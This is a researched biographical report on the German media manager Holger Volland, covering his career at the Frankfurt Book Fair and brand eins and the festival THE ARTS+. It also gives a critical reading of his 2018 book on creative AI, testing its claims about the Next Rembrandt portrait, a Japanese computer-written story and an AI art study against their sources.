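# Holger Volland: from the Frankfurt Book Fair to writing about artificial intelligence and culture

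## Education and career: what employers and publishers record

Holger Volland is a German media manager and author. In January 2022 he joined the board of brand eins, a business publisher in Hamburg, and he was still its chief executive in mid-2026. Before that he worked for about eleven years at the Frankfurt Book Fair, where he became a vice president. He has written three books on digital technology. The first, published in 2018, is about how artificial intelligence shapes what people feel and think. His background is in internet agencies and the book trade, not AI research.

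The Frankfurt Book Fair (Frankfurter Buchmesse) is publishing's largest trade fair, where publishers and agents meet every year to trade rights and present books. Frankfurter Buchmesse's press release *New to the team* (2018) gives figures of over 7,300 exhibitors from 102 countries and around 286,000 visitors. Brand eins is both a company, brand eins Medien AG, and its monthly business magazine. The magazine sold an average of 52,811 copies in 2025, according to brand eins' *Titelprofil* (2026), a fact sheet for advertisers.

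In machine learning, software derives rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A program given thousands of photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", for example, adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video.

### Two biographies with one employer in common

Most of the public information about Volland's early career comes from two short biographies: the author profile at Beltz, which published his 2018 book, and a single sentence in the press notice of 17 January 2022 in which brand eins (2022) announced his appointment. Both companies had an interest in presenting him well, and both probably relied on what he told them. The only employer before the Book Fair that both biographies mention is the Berlin agency Pixelpark.

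| Station before the Book Fair | Beltz | brand eins |
|---|---|---|
| Study of information science | yes | no mention |
| Pixelpark | yes, in Berlin and New York | yes, in management |
| A consultancy of his own | yes | no mention |
| New Economy Business School | yes, as its head | no mention |
| Design teaching in Wismar | yes | no mention |
| Art exhibitions in Argentina and Germany | yes, as curator | no mention |
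| Metadesign | no mention | yes, in management |
| Leipziger & Partner | no mention | yes, in management |

The two versions do not contradict each other. A publisher selling a book on culture had good reason to mention art exhibitions and design teaching, while a company introducing a new executive would naturally mention management posts. The brand eins sentence also joins its three firms with the German word for "or", which suggests they are examples rather than a full list. Neither biography names a university or a degree, or gives a date for anything before the Book Fair.

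Volland studied information science, which deals with how people collect, order, store and find information. The field traditionally studies libraries and databases, and it overlaps with computer science but is separate from it. Of the two sources, only Beltz mentions his degree subject, so the evidence for it is one line in an author profile.

The designer Eku Wand and the entrepreneur Paulus Neef founded Pixelpark in Berlin in 1991. It was among the first multimedia agencies in Germany. Such agencies combined text, pictures, sound and animation into interactive products, which in the early 1990s were mostly CD-ROMs and information terminals. When companies began to want websites, the same teams of designers, writers and programmers built them. By about 2010, Pixelpark described itself as the head of a group of companies selling communications, e-business and technology services, in Drupal's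 *Rouven Volk*, a profile on the site of a software conference in Copenhagen.

The best evidence for when Volland worked at Pixelpark is indirect. The introduction to a February 2024 interview, Frankfurter Buchmesse's *The most exciting developments for the industry are taking place*, credits him with more than 25 years of experience of digital transformation in media and culture, which would have begun no later than early 1999. If it began at Pixelpark, he worked there during the boom years of the internet agencies, but the introduction does not name the firm. His role is also unclear. Beltz calls him an "internet pioneer" at Pixelpark and brand eins places him in its management, which could describe one job in two ways, a rise through the company, or two separate periods there.

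According to Beltz, the consultancy and the New Economy Business School came after Pixelpark. The school's name fits the period, since "new economy" was a late-1990s term for internet business that went out of fashion after technology shares crashed in 2000. Volland taught design in Wismar, a town on Germany's Baltic coast, during the same years. Beltz does not name the consultancy. It describes the exhibitions as important contemporary art shows but gives no titles, venues or artists that would let a reader check this.

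The other two firms on the brand eins list are Metadesign and Leipziger & Partner. Metadesign is a brand design consultancy, founded in Berlin in 1979, whose clients have included the city's public transport company, Volkswagen and Audi. Leipziger & Partner was a public relations agency. It is not known how long Volland worked at either firm or which came first.

### From the booksellers' association to the fair

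Both biographies leave out the job Volland held before joining the Book Fair. *Holger Volland to head Conferences / Creative Industries division*, an item from Knowledgespeak, a news service for scientific publishing, reports that he was head of marketing and communications at the Börsenverein des Deutschen Buchhandels, the association of German publishers and booksellers, until 2010. His job was to run the association's communications and strengthen the book industry's position, particularly in culture, education and politics.

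Before taking a senior post at the Book Fair, Volland worked for its owner, the Börsenverein, and knew the association's members, who are also the fair's German customers. A reader of the brand eins notice would wrongly suppose that he came to the fair straight from the agency world. The date he joined the Börsenverein is also missing from the record.

The Knowledgespeak item is undated, but it must be from 2011 because it describes a digital initiative that the fair had launched in 2010 and planned to expand "this year". According to the item, Volland had been working on a conference programme since the beginning of the year. His first post was head of the Conferences / Creative Industries division, with a seat in the management team of Ausstellungs- und Messe GmbH, the company that runs the fair.

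Volland was also responsible for the fair's digital initiative, Frankfurt SPARKS. One of its projects was StoryDrive, which a second item from Knowledgespeak describes as a two-day conference, on 12 and 13 October 2011, with a "crossmedia marketplace" beside it. Crossmedia means carrying a story or its characters across several media, such as from a novel into a film and a game. StoryDrive was for people working in publishing, other media, technology and marketing. Volland was thus bringing other industries into the book fair five years before he founded THE ARTS+, its event for digital culture, in 2016.

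The brand eins notice describes Volland as vice president of the Book Fair for the past ten years. That roughly matches his whole time at the fair, about eleven years, but he may not have been vice president throughout, because Knowledgespeak called him head of a division in 2011. The earliest dated use of the higher title in this report's sources is from June 2017, when BookMachine's *Interview with Holger Volland* (2017) introduced him as Vice President Business Development. He may have held the title for years by then, or the notice may have included his earlier post in the ten years.

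### What the vice presidency covered

By July 2018, Volland's title had expanded to Vice President Business Development & Sales. Business development means looking for new customers, products and sources of income. Sales at a trade fair mainly means renting stands to exhibitors and selling them services.

Volland's responsibilities included business development for international trade customers. In the summer of 2018 Frankfurter Buchmesse hired Matthäus Cygan from the publishing group Random House as director of this area and announced that he would report to Volland. Cygan was to devise strategies, products and services for publishers abroad and supervise rights and licensing activities for the fair's Frankfurt Rights Meeting and Literary Agents & Scouts Centre.

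Publishers travel to Frankfurt in large part to buy and sell rights. A German house that wants to publish an American novel has to buy the German-language rights from the American publisher or the author's agent, and scouts look for such books on behalf of publishers in other countries. Cygan reported to Volland, so Volland's area included part of this trade. This made his role much more commercial than the Beltz profile's portrayal of him as a festival founder suggests.

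Volland was one of several vice presidents. The same press release names Katja Böhne as Vice President Marketing & Communications. Juergen Boos had led the organisation for more than 20 years when it announced in January 2026 that Joachim Kaufmann would succeed him that autumn (Frankfurter Buchmesse, 2026), so Boos was its head throughout Volland's time there. An undated speaker profile, Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Holger Volland*, reverses the order of Volland's title to Vice President Sales & Business Development and lists his duties as international business development and THE ARTS+. It mentions his second book, published in 2021, so it probably dates from near the end of his time at the fair.

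In a set of slides called *The Evolution of Content*, Volland (2014) divided the history of publishing into three periods. From 1450 to 1988, content and container were the same thing. One author wrote one product with one rights owner, and it travelled from publisher to distributor to bookshop to reader. From 1988 to 2010, content was "liberated", and publishers added value by offering it in several containers, such as the printed book, the e-book and print on demand. Since 2010, content had been "atomized". Value now came from context, and products included serials, personalised editions, bundles, apps, databases and very small licences.

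The dates on the slides are schematic, but they illustrate the problem facing someone in his job clearly enough. A fair that depends on the book trade has to find out what else its customers could sell, and to whom, once the book is only one form among many.

### The move to brand eins

According to the notice of 17 January 2022, brand eins Medien AG had appointed Volland to its management board (*Vorstand*) beside the two founders, Gabriele Fischer and Susanne Risch. In a German stock corporation, the management board runs the company, and a supervisory board appoints and oversees it.

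Fischer welcomed Volland as a digital expert, an entrepreneur and someone who brings about change, and she also gave the company's plans as a reason for choosing him. It intended to invest more in networking and dialogue formats that bring people together online and in person, develop new formats, expand its partnerships and introduce new ways of selling its products. Much of this resembles his work in Frankfurt, where he was responsible for conferences and business development. That probably explains the choice better than his writing on AI, which does not appear in the notice.

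When Volland joined brand eins, the company already had other products besides its magazine. By its own description, these included publications for corporate clients, statistical reports with firms such as the coffee retailer Tchibo, industry rankings, podcasts and a training programme for managers.

The text of the notice describes Volland only as joining the board, but the legal details at the foot of the page list its three members with *Vorsitz* (chair) after his name. He therefore joined as chair of a board that included both founders. Later English-language profiles call him CEO, the usual translation for the chair of a German management board.

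Later changes at the company are much harder to establish. NEXT Conference's *Toni Willkommen*, an undated speaker profile, lists Willkommen as the company's Chief Growth & Brand Officer, after earlier work for the magazines Stern and Geo and at the consultancy Accenture Song. The company also publishes books, including Volland's third, which the retailer listing Galaxus' *Overload* dates to 14 May 2024. Its offices have moved within Hamburg, from Friesenweg to Shanghaiallee. Each of these developments would fit the plans of January 2022, but these sources don't show who decided on them or whether the post and the book line already existed when Volland arrived.

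The magazine sold an average of 52,811 copies in 2025, of which 20,150, a little under two fifths, went to subscribers. To judge a chief executive by these figures, one would also need those for 2021 and a comparison with the printed magazine market as a whole. In 2026 brand eins still lists Fischer as editor-in-chief.

Volland's position as CEO of brand eins Medien AG is well documented up to the middle of 2026. He probably still holds it, but this is unconfirmed. The Book Fair introduced him as CEO in February 2024. The latest evidence is *Holger Volland*, a speaker page from the freelancers' event Freelance Unlocked, which calls him CEO and board member and lists a talk he gave on 11 June 2026. The page is promotional, and its biography may be older than the talk. The advertisers' fact sheet from the same summer does not name the board. The company's entry in the Hamburg commercial register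 (HRB 79 864) would show whether he still holds the post, because German corporations must register every change to their management boards.

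## THE ARTS+ and the computer-made portrait that prompted a book

THE ARTS+ was a trade fair and conference for digital culture, which Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Raising topics for debate* (2016) presented as "a new fair within the Frankfurt Book Fair". It first opened on Wednesday 19 October 2016 in Hall 4.1, with a one-day conference and a five-day exhibition. Volland traces his first book on AI to the evening before the opening, when he unwrapped a new portrait in the style of Rembrandt that an advertising agency had produced with software and a 3D printer.

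### Two founders

Volland co-founded THE ARTS+ with Christiane zu Salm, a media entrepreneur and art collector, though he is usually described as its founder. In his 2017 interview with BookMachine, he says "we founded" it. Frankfurter Buchmesse (2016) announced the event in July 2016 as a partnership between zu Salm and the fair, and its recap of the first year, *THE ARTS+ launched to great Success!*, calls both Volland and zu Salm "co-founder". A year later, *THE ARTS+ examines relationship between digitalisation, creativity and society* (Frankfurter Buchmesse, 2017) calls Volland "founder of THE ARTS+" and does not mention zu Salm. It is unclear whose idea the event was, but zu Salm called the Book Fair "the ideal partner for me", which suggests that the idea was at least partly hers.

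Zu Salm argued that the upheaval in music, film and publishing was now reaching the art market, and that almost every creative field would have to renegotiate its intellectual property. Volland told BookMachine that architects, game developers, heads of art collections and publishers all create or curate cultural content, and that any of it can be digitised. A museum that has scanned its paintings can offer them to an app developer or a publisher, much as an author's agent offers a novel. Such businesses needed a place to meet, and Volland wanted the Book Fair to provide it.

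This was also a convenient argument for a fair that depends on the trade in rights. Volland told AFP that the fair had always been about content "regardless of its format", as Fitzpatrick reported in *Frankfurt fair shakes up book world with art, tech gadgets*. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a shared format leads to a shared market. A publicly funded museum and a games studio may both store their work as files but have few customers in common.

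The first edition had 51 exhibitors and partners, including the Google Cultural Institute, the art publisher TASCHEN, the Van Gogh Museum, the piano maker Steinway and Europeana, a digital platform for European cultural collections. Visitors could try virtual reality and look at 3D-printed art. The painter David Hockney presented his digital painting techniques and a large-format book of his work.

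Frankfurter Buchmesse counted 120,000 visitors to THE ARTS+ in 2016, when it expected 277,000 at the whole fair, but did not explain how it counted them. In 2019, and probably earlier, an ordinary Book Fair ticket also admitted people to THE ARTS+, so most of those counted may have just been walking through the hall. The opening conference, which sold out with 240 participants, is a better guide to how many people came specifically for THE ARTS+.

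### From marketplace to think tank

Volland held two preview events for the second edition. In London on 5 July 2017, at an event held with BookMachine, he talked to Alex Flowers of the Victoria & Albert Museum and the consultant Fiona Romeo about how museums can coordinate their apps, games, online courses and social media. Two days later, at a press conference in Berlin, the start-up Refrakt showed how a phone can animate centuries-old paintings. Robert Lehmann of Google Arts & Culture also presented a high-resolution view of Marc Chagall's ceiling in the Paris opera house.

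AI was prominent that October. The artists' collective robotlab had programmed an industrial robot, of a type normally used to build cars, to compose and write out manifestos. It produced up to 80 a day in three languages, according to Frankfurter Buchmesse's *THE ARTS+ builds on successful premiere* (2017). The speakers included the AI expert Ahmed Elgammal. By 2019 the programme had its own "Creative AI" conference, then in its second year, according to Frankfurter Buchmesse's *THE ARTS+/B3 Future of Culture Festival 2019* (2019).

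| Edition | Description at the time | Recorded size |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | marketplace for the business of creativity | almost 2,000 square metres, 51 exhibitors and partners, 150 speakers |
| 2017 | business festival | 3,000 square metres, 54 exhibitors and 31 further partners, 120 speakers |
| 2018 | Future of Culture Festival | over 100 experts at its Innovation Summit |
| 2019 | Future of Culture Festival, joint with the B3 Biennial of the Moving Image | no figures found |

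The event's new name in 2018, given in Kunstkraftwerk Leipzig's *Future of Culture Festival*, replaced business with culture. The event was also moving into politics. Its Innovation Summit drew some 70 people from politics and creative organisations in 2017. The next year, 14 European partners presented a manifesto there on what holds back innovation in the creative sectors, according to Frankfurter Buchmesse's *European Manifesto on Supporting Innovation for Cultural & Creative Sectors* (2018).

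On 17 October 2019 the manifesto led to a permanent body, the Content Innovation Council. Its members included the Berlin film festival's market, the Federation of European Publishers and the Austrian media-art organisation Ars Electronica. The council chose three problems to work on: too little investment, too few people with both technological and business skills, and outdated business models. Volland said the Börsenverein group was expanding "the concept of THE ARTS+ as a think tank" (Frankfurter Buchmesse, *Newly launched Content Innovation Council to strengthen Europe’s cultural and creative sectors*, 2019).

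The festival continued alongside the think tank. That same month it was selling trade tickets from 75 euros and was advertised as a "showroom of the future" (Frankfurter Buchmesse (2019)). Volland had already stated a political aim on the last day of the 2016 fair, when he said he wanted to promote a European network for innovation in the creative industries, according to Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Debates on cultural identity and on intellectual property set the tone* (2016).

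It is not clear when THE ARTS+ ended. Its last documented edition was in October 2019, and the council planned to meet again at the Berlin film festival in February 2020. The pandemic kept the Book Fair from holding its usual exhibition in October 2020, so the festival may have lapsed. But the fair's speaker profile of Volland, from 2021 or later, still lists THE ARTS+.

### The parcel in Hall 4.1

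Volland's first book, *Die kreative Macht der Maschinen* ("The Creative Power of Machines"), opens with the fullest account of the unwrapping (Volland, 2018). On a Tuesday evening in autumn 2016, he was standing in the new area for digital culture while workers laid carpets and put up signs. A courier came out of the goods lift with a large, flat parcel for stand Q 103. Volland signed for it, carried it to the stand and set it on a wooden easel. It was meant for an event the next day, but he was too curious to wait.

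Under the bubble wrap he found a portrait of a bearded man with a hat and a white collar. He ran his fingers over the surface, and it felt like plastic, not oil paint. The longer he looked, the more alive the man seemed. He writes that his positive attitude to technology then wavered for the first time in his life, and that he felt a "diffuse fear" of a future in which machines take over roles that had belonged to people.

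The record supports the setting. The evening must have been 18 October, and the event the next day was presumably the conference, where Bas Korsten, the advertising agency's creative director, showed the portrait.

Volland says this moment started his research for the book. For almost a year he read everything he could find, including studies predicting that robots would help people at work and others predicting that robots would take their jobs. He talked to people from technology companies, scientists, artists and musicians. He also ran an online survey on hopes and fears about AI among people in his personal network, who are unlikely to be typical of the public. He says fear and euphoria alternated throughout. The book's page files are dated 19 December 2017, fourteen months after that evening, which is consistent with his account. Volland names none of his interviewees in this opening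 account and gives no numbers for the survey.

### How the portrait was made

The picture is called The Next Rembrandt, and it began as a commission from a bank. ING, which sponsors Dutch art, wanted to show that it was innovative, and its agency, J. Walter Thompson Amsterdam, proposed a new Rembrandt made from data. Microsoft supplied computing power, Delft University of Technology advised on brushwork and printing, and experts from two Dutch museums advised on the painter. The agency unveiled the result in Amsterdam on 5 April 2016. Its press release, J. Walter Thompson Amsterdam's *Can technology and data bring back to life one of the greatest*, sets out the process:

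1. The team collected 3D scans and digital files of all 346 known Rembrandt paintings and raised their resolution with deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered networks of simple computing units.
2. It chose to make a portrait, because Rembrandt painted more portraits than anything else. With the Rembrandt experts, it sorted the people in them into demographic groups and settled on a white man between thirty and forty, with facial hair, black clothes, a white collar and a hat, facing right.
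3. A facial recognition algorithm identified the geometric patterns Rembrandt typically used for human features. The software then generated new features from those patterns.
4. The separate features went together into a face and upper body, following Rembrandt's proportions.
5. Delft helped to create a height map, which records how far the surface stands out at each point, so that the computer could imitate brushstrokes.
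6. A 3D printer laid down 13 layers of ink, one on top of another.

The team also wanted the picture to have a single strong light from above, according to Oliver's interview with Emmanuel Flores, the project's director of technology, in *Creating a new Rembrandt with big data*. Flores said that the team filtered the data to tell the system what to pay attention to, but did not control the output. Some results surprised him, such as finely detailed facial hair. People had labelled the paintings digitally before the software looked for patterns in them, according to Boing Boing's *Computer paints a "new Rembrandt" and prints it in 3D* (2016).

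Volland gives the software much more credit. He writes that a "creative artificial intelligence", his term for programs that make their own music, images or designs, thought up the man in the picture and controlled the composition, the lighting and even the facial expression. His account of the sitter is mostly wrong. People chose the man's sex, age, beard, clothes and pose before the software generated a face, and they asked for the lighting too. The software produced the particular shape of the features, which nobody drew or specified. The press release describes no step in which software chose an expression, so the look that unsettled Volland may have been a by-product of combining typical eyes with a typical mouth.

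People decided to aim for the most typical sitter, although one could point out in Volland's defence that the team took its choices from the data. Hyperallergic's *Too Rembrandt to Fail* quotes the claim that the picture is "100% Rembrandt" because data on his work lay behind every decision. With a different brief, however, the same statistics could have led to an old woman or to someone Rembrandt would hardly ever have painted.

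The agency had good reason to exaggerate the machine's part, since it entered the campaign for advertising awards as a story of "man versus machine", with data as the painter, as Love the Work's *Digital Craft > DATA* (2016) shows. That makes the human decisions described in its own press release more believable. The press release does not make clear whether a person or a program put the face together, and *THE NEXT REMBRANDT*, by Science Gallery Dublin, which exhibited the picture, also calls the division between computer and human work unclear. Flores told Oliver, "I still look at it as a tool".

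Volland also overstates the praise of an expert, the art historian Gary Schwartz. He reports Schwartz as saying that the developers had succeeded in identifying what makes a Rembrandt a Rembrandt. In the press release, Schwartz praises only the attempt, crediting them with "setting themselves to identify" those features. Volland leaves out Schwartz's further comment that no one will claim Rembrandt "can be reduced to an algorithm".

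Volland's claim that he could not have picked the portrait out among real Rembrandts in a museum is better supported. In Apollo's *Very clever software, but not great art*, the reviewer thought it might well fool some visitors in a gloomy gallery, but found that it captured only a generic look and no human soul.

### Fear in 2018, fascination in 2019

Volland retold the story in an essay for LINK Niedersachsen's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Kunst und Kultur*, which documents a May 2019 conference on AI in the arts. He keeps the goods lift, the courier and the bubble wrap, and again says that an AI thought everything up. He describes a livelier hall, with loud music, a robot arm, virtual reality headsets and a lectern for Hockney, but leaves out the plastic surface, the doubt and the fear. Instead, he notices that he has been treating the picture as if a painter had considered every detail,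 and he concludes that his fascination with creative AI began with a "fake Rembrandt".

The two versions do not contradict each other, because the book describes both fascination and fear, while the essay describes only the fascination. Several of the essay's phrases match the book's almost word for word, including those about the light in the hall and the sitter who seems about to speak in old Dutch dialect. Volland evidently reworked his earlier text, so the essay is not an independent recollection of the evening. The occasion may explain the change of mood, since the book was meant to show both opportunities and dangers, whereas the conference launched a funding programme meant to interest artists in AI.

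Neither version can establish that the portrait turned Volland towards AI. People often use one scene to explain a gradual change, and an author needs an opening. In the book he asks why he had not noticed before that machines were becoming creative in so many fields. Yet he already knew of the Rembrandt project and had helped to bring it to his own conference. In July 2016, three months before the parcel arrived, he publicly said he was looking forward to hearing Korsten, "the creative director behind 'The Next Rembrandt'", at the event. The same Frankfurter Buchmesse announcement listed AI among the technologies on the programme.

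The encounter may still have changed how he felt about a subject he already dealt with at work, since seeing a picture up close is different from booking its maker as a speaker. His public statements from the following months neither confirm nor rule this out. In a June 2017 interview with BookMachine, when by his own account he was in the middle of his research, he listed AI, along with virtual reality and 3D printing, as a theme of the coming festival. He didn't mention the portrait or any worries, but he was promoting the event and was unlikely to voice doubts there.

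## The 2018 book on AI and culture and its argument

Beltz published the 253-page *Die kreative Macht der Maschinen* in 2018. Volland sets out its argument in the introduction and the opening of the chapter on language (pages 9 to 32), which Beltz also released as a free sample. The later chapters apply the argument to other parts of life and may qualify some of his blunt opening claims.

The introduction begins with Volland's grandmother, who refused to take money from her bank's new cash machine because nobody would be there to help if she were cheated. Volland got his first computer as a child and checks a hotel's wifi before the mattress, so he did not share her view. By the end of the introduction, he grants that she had a point, because people who leave decisions to machines alone have nobody to hold responsible.

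### From scanned paintings to steered lives

Volland begins his argument with digitisation, writing that language, pictures, films, music, architecture and even sex are turning into data that AI developers everywhere can use for training. Google and other companies were scanning cultural works in high resolution, and he expected a complete database of the world's art before long. Software had already found patterns in the human genome that no person could have picked out, and he thought it could do the same with the colours of paintings or the contents of libraries.

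He illustrates machine learning with a spam filter. A filter with a fixed rule to block every message containing the word "Viagra" also blocks a doctor's newsletter about the drug, but lets through an advertisement for a "blue pill". A filter that learns uses what recipients do with their mail. If many people move messages about a "blue pill" to the spam folder, the filter starts to block them. It lets the newsletter through, because a message full of medical terms and without "Buy now!" is rarely spam.

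Volland writes that companies pay for this research because they are betting that the most profitable firms will soon be those with the cleverest algorithms, not the best staff. He gives three commercial reasons for teaching machines to use language. Software that talks like a person can replace call-centre workers, computer-generated text is cheap, and software that has processed people's books and documents captures more about them than an anthropologist could. He sums this up in the chapter's heading, which says that machines read Shakespeare so that they can steer our lives.

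Volland then writes that AI already affects how people think, act and feel, mostly without their noticing, and that this influence is hard to trace. He calls learning programs black boxes because they find their own way to a solution and an observer sees only the task and the answer. Even specialists often cannot say why a program took a particular route.

Volland argues that stopping them would be impossible because the business is too big, the data are too tempting for politicians, the products are too convenient for users, and preventing a technology has never worked. But he says people can and must shape the technology's influence on their own lives and on society. To do so, he writes, they need to understand roughly how the programs work, so that they can decide when not to use them. He also wants transparency, control and a say for citizens and politicians, though he names no law, authority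 or technical test in the introduction that would provide them.

The historical claim is too strong, since many countries forbid human cloning, but the argument hardly depends on it. Volland wants people to be able to refuse particular uses, which they could do without halting research.

The book has the least evidence for its claims about feelings. Volland himself writes that nobody knows how daily contact with talking and writing machines will affect the human psyche. This is hard to reconcile with the subtitle's claim that artificial intelligences "determine" what we will feel and think tomorrow. If they did, his call for public participation would be pointless. In the text, he mostly writes of influence, which is easier to defend and is enough to support his conclusion.

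### Creative, weak and strong

Volland defines AI broadly, as any technology for intelligent tasks that only people could do before. "Strong AI" would be a machine capable of essentially everything the human mind can do, and he says it exists only in theory. He calls all existing AI "weak" because each program masters only one field, such as recognising text or copying Rembrandts, though often better than people do. Both definitions concern ability and leave open whether a machine could have experiences or intentions of its own.

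Volland at first uses his term "creative artificial intelligence" (in German *Kreative Künstliche Intelligenz* or KKI) only for programs that make works of their own. In *Why Artificial Intelligence determines what we feel and think*, an English excerpt on the Book Fair's website, Volland (2018) discusses a program that analyses Rembrandt's portraits and reuses their features. He accepts the likely objection that it is no great master and concedes that it has no style of its own, but he still finds it "quite creative" in inventing a new picture. He argues that great painters also began by copying, so the programs may still be learning their craft.

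A few pages later in the German text, the term "creative AI" is much broader and includes programs that take over tasks which used to require human creativity and that find their own solutions without a programmer's help. A program that assesses loan applications might fit this description, even though it doesn't make art.

With the wider definition, Volland can treat the Rembrandt portrait and the hidden influence of algorithms as one development, though they are partly separate. A program can influence people by choosing which news reports they see without writing any of them, and a computer-made chorale may influence nobody. His warning about influence would therefore still hold even if no machine were ever creative.

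Volland also writes that creative programs succeed mainly because they never stop learning. But many programs learn during training and then stay the same until someone trains them again. He speaks of "artificial intelligences" in the plural, "quite unscientifically," as he admits, because they act so independently that they resemble living beings. He asks whether computers might soon be the successors of Goethe and Rembrandt, and whether humanity faces a second Copernican revolution, in which it learns that it is not the only creator of culture.

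### The story that nearly won a prize

The chapter on language opens in the Nuremberg bookshop where Volland's mother worked. She told him that reading all the books there would take thousands of years. He then introduces an "author" that had read countless books in a very short time, the program behind *The Day a Computer Writes a Novel*. He says the computer scientist Hitoshi Matsubara trained it to write novels. The novel was entered for the Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Award, a Japanese literary prize that accepts work by machines. In Volland's account, it reached the second-to-last round, and the judges praised its structure and found only small weaknesses in the characters.

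Satoshi Sato, who built the text generator for Matsubara's project, describes something much more modest in *A Challenge to the Third Hoshi Shinichi Award* (2016). The "novel" was a short story of about 100 sentences. Sato's team wrote a sample story by hand, broke it into parts, and wrote rules and text fragments from which the software could put the story back together, so the program had not learned to write from literature. They also added alternatives so that the software could vary the result. One rule might call for a description of the weather and another for a description of the room. Small programs kept the details consistent, so that the air conditioner would be running on a hot day when the owner was at home. The software chose among the permitted options and joined the sentences, and the team submitted the text unchanged.

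Preparing each story took about a month, and Sato says none of that work was automatic. Electric Literature's *Will the Next J.K. Rowling Be a Robot?* reports Matsubara's estimate that people did about 80% of the work. Motherboard reported that the team had outlined the plot, chosen the characters' gender and prepared the words and sentences.

There is also no evidence that the story came close to winning. The competition had four rounds, and the judges did not know who or what had written the entries. The organisers later disclosed that one of four publicly known computer-aided stories had passed the first round, but Sato does not say which. Two of the four came from his team. The other two came from a rival project that worked the other way round, in which AI programs played Werewolf and a person turned the record of the game into a story. A human may therefore have written every sentence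 of the entry that got through.

The judges' praise probably did not come from the judges either. On 21 March 2016, a science-fiction novelist named Hase commented on all four stories at the project's public meeting in Tokyo. He was surprised by the good prose and the "proper novels", and named character development as a challenge for the future, according to Dentsu-ho's *AI Novel Creation Project Reports on Submission to Nikkei's "Seiichi Hoshi Award"* (2016). Volland attributes a similar verdict to the jury, and may have taken it from a press report that had already confused Hase's comments with the jury's. A blurb for Volland's e-book goes further and credits algorithms with "prize-winning novels".

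The mistake matters because Volland uses the story to show that machines learn to write by reading the best human authors. The program in Japan did not learn this way, so it is not evidence for his claim. He was still right about where the technology was heading, since software that learns from enormous quantities of text now writes fluent stories.

### Who promoted the book

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find, and most of the public response came from organisations with an interest in it. *Why artificial intelligence dictates what we will think and feel tomorrow*, the English description from the publisher, Beltz, reports that Beltz sold the rights to Turkey. It presents Volland as both fascinated and concerned, and says he concludes that smart technology can enrich people's lives while they still decide where they are heading, but only if they "finally wake up" and look at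 it critically.

Volland's employer promoted the book too. The excerpt on the Book Fair's website came with an advertisement for the next edition of THE ARTS+. On 12 October 2018 the festival held its first "Frankfurt AI Conference", a two-hour session on the opportunities and potential of AI. Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Programme highlights* (2018) introduced Volland there as both the festival's founder and the book's author. According to the page with the excerpt, two years of meetings with THE ARTS+ experts "turned into a book". This account is compatible with the story of the parcel in Hall 4.1, but it makes the book look more like a product of his job.

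### Endless variations on one pattern

In his 2019 essay on AI in the arts, Volland is more careful about what machines can do. He separates the creative process from its result. A person who makes something keeps comparing it, consciously or not, with an identity formed by upbringing, learning and experience. The process starts with a problem and goes through reflection and rejected drafts, and the finished work adds to the person's experience. Algorithms have no identity, past or senses to make this comparison with. Volland suggests that they may not need these, because their programmers only want results comparable to human work.

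One of Volland's examples is DeepBach, a program that composes in the style of Johann Sebastian Bach. It fills in the other voices when given the melody of a chorale. Another is the Berlin painter Roman Lipski, who works with an algorithm that analyses his pictures, takes them apart and recombines them into something new. The software's output becomes part of Lipski's process, which blurs the distinction between process and result.

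Volland exaggerates when he writes that creative AI needs no process and produces its results at once. A trained program may produce a picture in seconds, but training it can involve long cycles of attempts and corrections. It does lack the kind of process he describes in people, which draws on the lives they have lived.

Volland derives the idea of "serial creation" from the speed of production. Factories could already make many copies of one design, but a program that has learned how a Bach chorale works can produce endless new chorales. He expected companies to choose such music for advertisements and shops because it would cost less than a human composer's, and people to lose any decisive role in designing online banners.

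He also feared that taste would become more uniform. His evidence is the typical Instagram portrait and the phone cameras that detect smiles, strengthen colours and make faces look younger. He writes that people would have to measure themselves against this machine perfection and would often feel inadequate. He cites no study for this, and the examples show only that phone makers had built certain preferences into their cameras.

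The predictions of more variety and more uniformity can both come true. The Japanese program is an example, though Volland does not use it this way. Sato calculated that its rules could generate more than a million different stories, but in every one, an AI program is dissatisfied with its situation, starts to write a novel and becomes absorbed in it.

### What 53 against 41 percent leaves out

To show that audiences accept machine art, the 2019 essay cites a study by Ahmed Elgammal, who had spoken at THE ARTS+ in 2017. According to Volland's summary, a jury compared AI pictures with abstract works from Art Basel 2016 and attributed 53% of the AI pictures to a human artist, but only 41% of the Art Basel works.

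The percentages are correct, but the summary omits the human-made pictures that did best. The study, *CAN* (2017), also included 25 paintings by Abstract Expressionists, many of them famous, which viewers attributed to a human 85% of the time. The two groups of human-made pictures together scored 62%, higher than the AI pictures.

The "jury" consisted of 18 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw one image at a time, said whether an artist or a computer had made it, and rated how much they liked it. Each image received ten answers. In a second experiment, the researchers asked who had made the picture only after other questions about it, hoping to get more considered answers.

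| Pictures | Judged human-made, first experiment | Judged human-made, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 85% |
| Elgammal's AI system | 53% | 75% |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% |
| Standard image generator (sharper version in the second experiment) | 35% | 65% |

In both experiments, the AI pictures scored higher than the Art Basel works but lower than the Abstract Expressionist ones. The omitted Abstract Expressionist group is an imperfect benchmark, since viewers may have recognised a famous painting or its style. The Art Basel group is imperfect for a different reason. The researchers removed works with clear figures or obvious brush strokes because these would have shown that a person made them. That was reasonable for a test of abstract images, but it left viewers without some of the best clues. Both times, they thought that more than half of the remaining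 works came from a computer, so the result may depend as much on how people see contemporary abstract art as on the quality of the AI pictures.

Volland also wrongly says that the system's training set consisted of Abstract Expressionist paintings. *CAN* lists 75,753 training pictures in 25 styles, from the early Renaissance to Pop Art, and fewer than 4% of them were Abstract Expressionist. He seems to have confused the training set with the comparison group that he left out.

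He is also right that the AI pictures scored higher than the Art Basel works for novelty, complexity and appeal. For example, the AI pictures averaged 3.27 for novelty on a five-point scale, and the Art Basel works averaged 2.69.

### Brilliant ideas, experience and intention

Despite these results, Volland wrote in 2019 that machine-made art would "always" lack brilliant, unusual and therefore individual ideas, as well as the personal experience that an artist brings to a work. Such individual and intended influences, he wrote, would have to wait for strong AI. This is a marked change from 2018, when he wondered whether computers might succeed Rembrandt. His 2019 argument also combines originality, experience and intention, which need separate tests.

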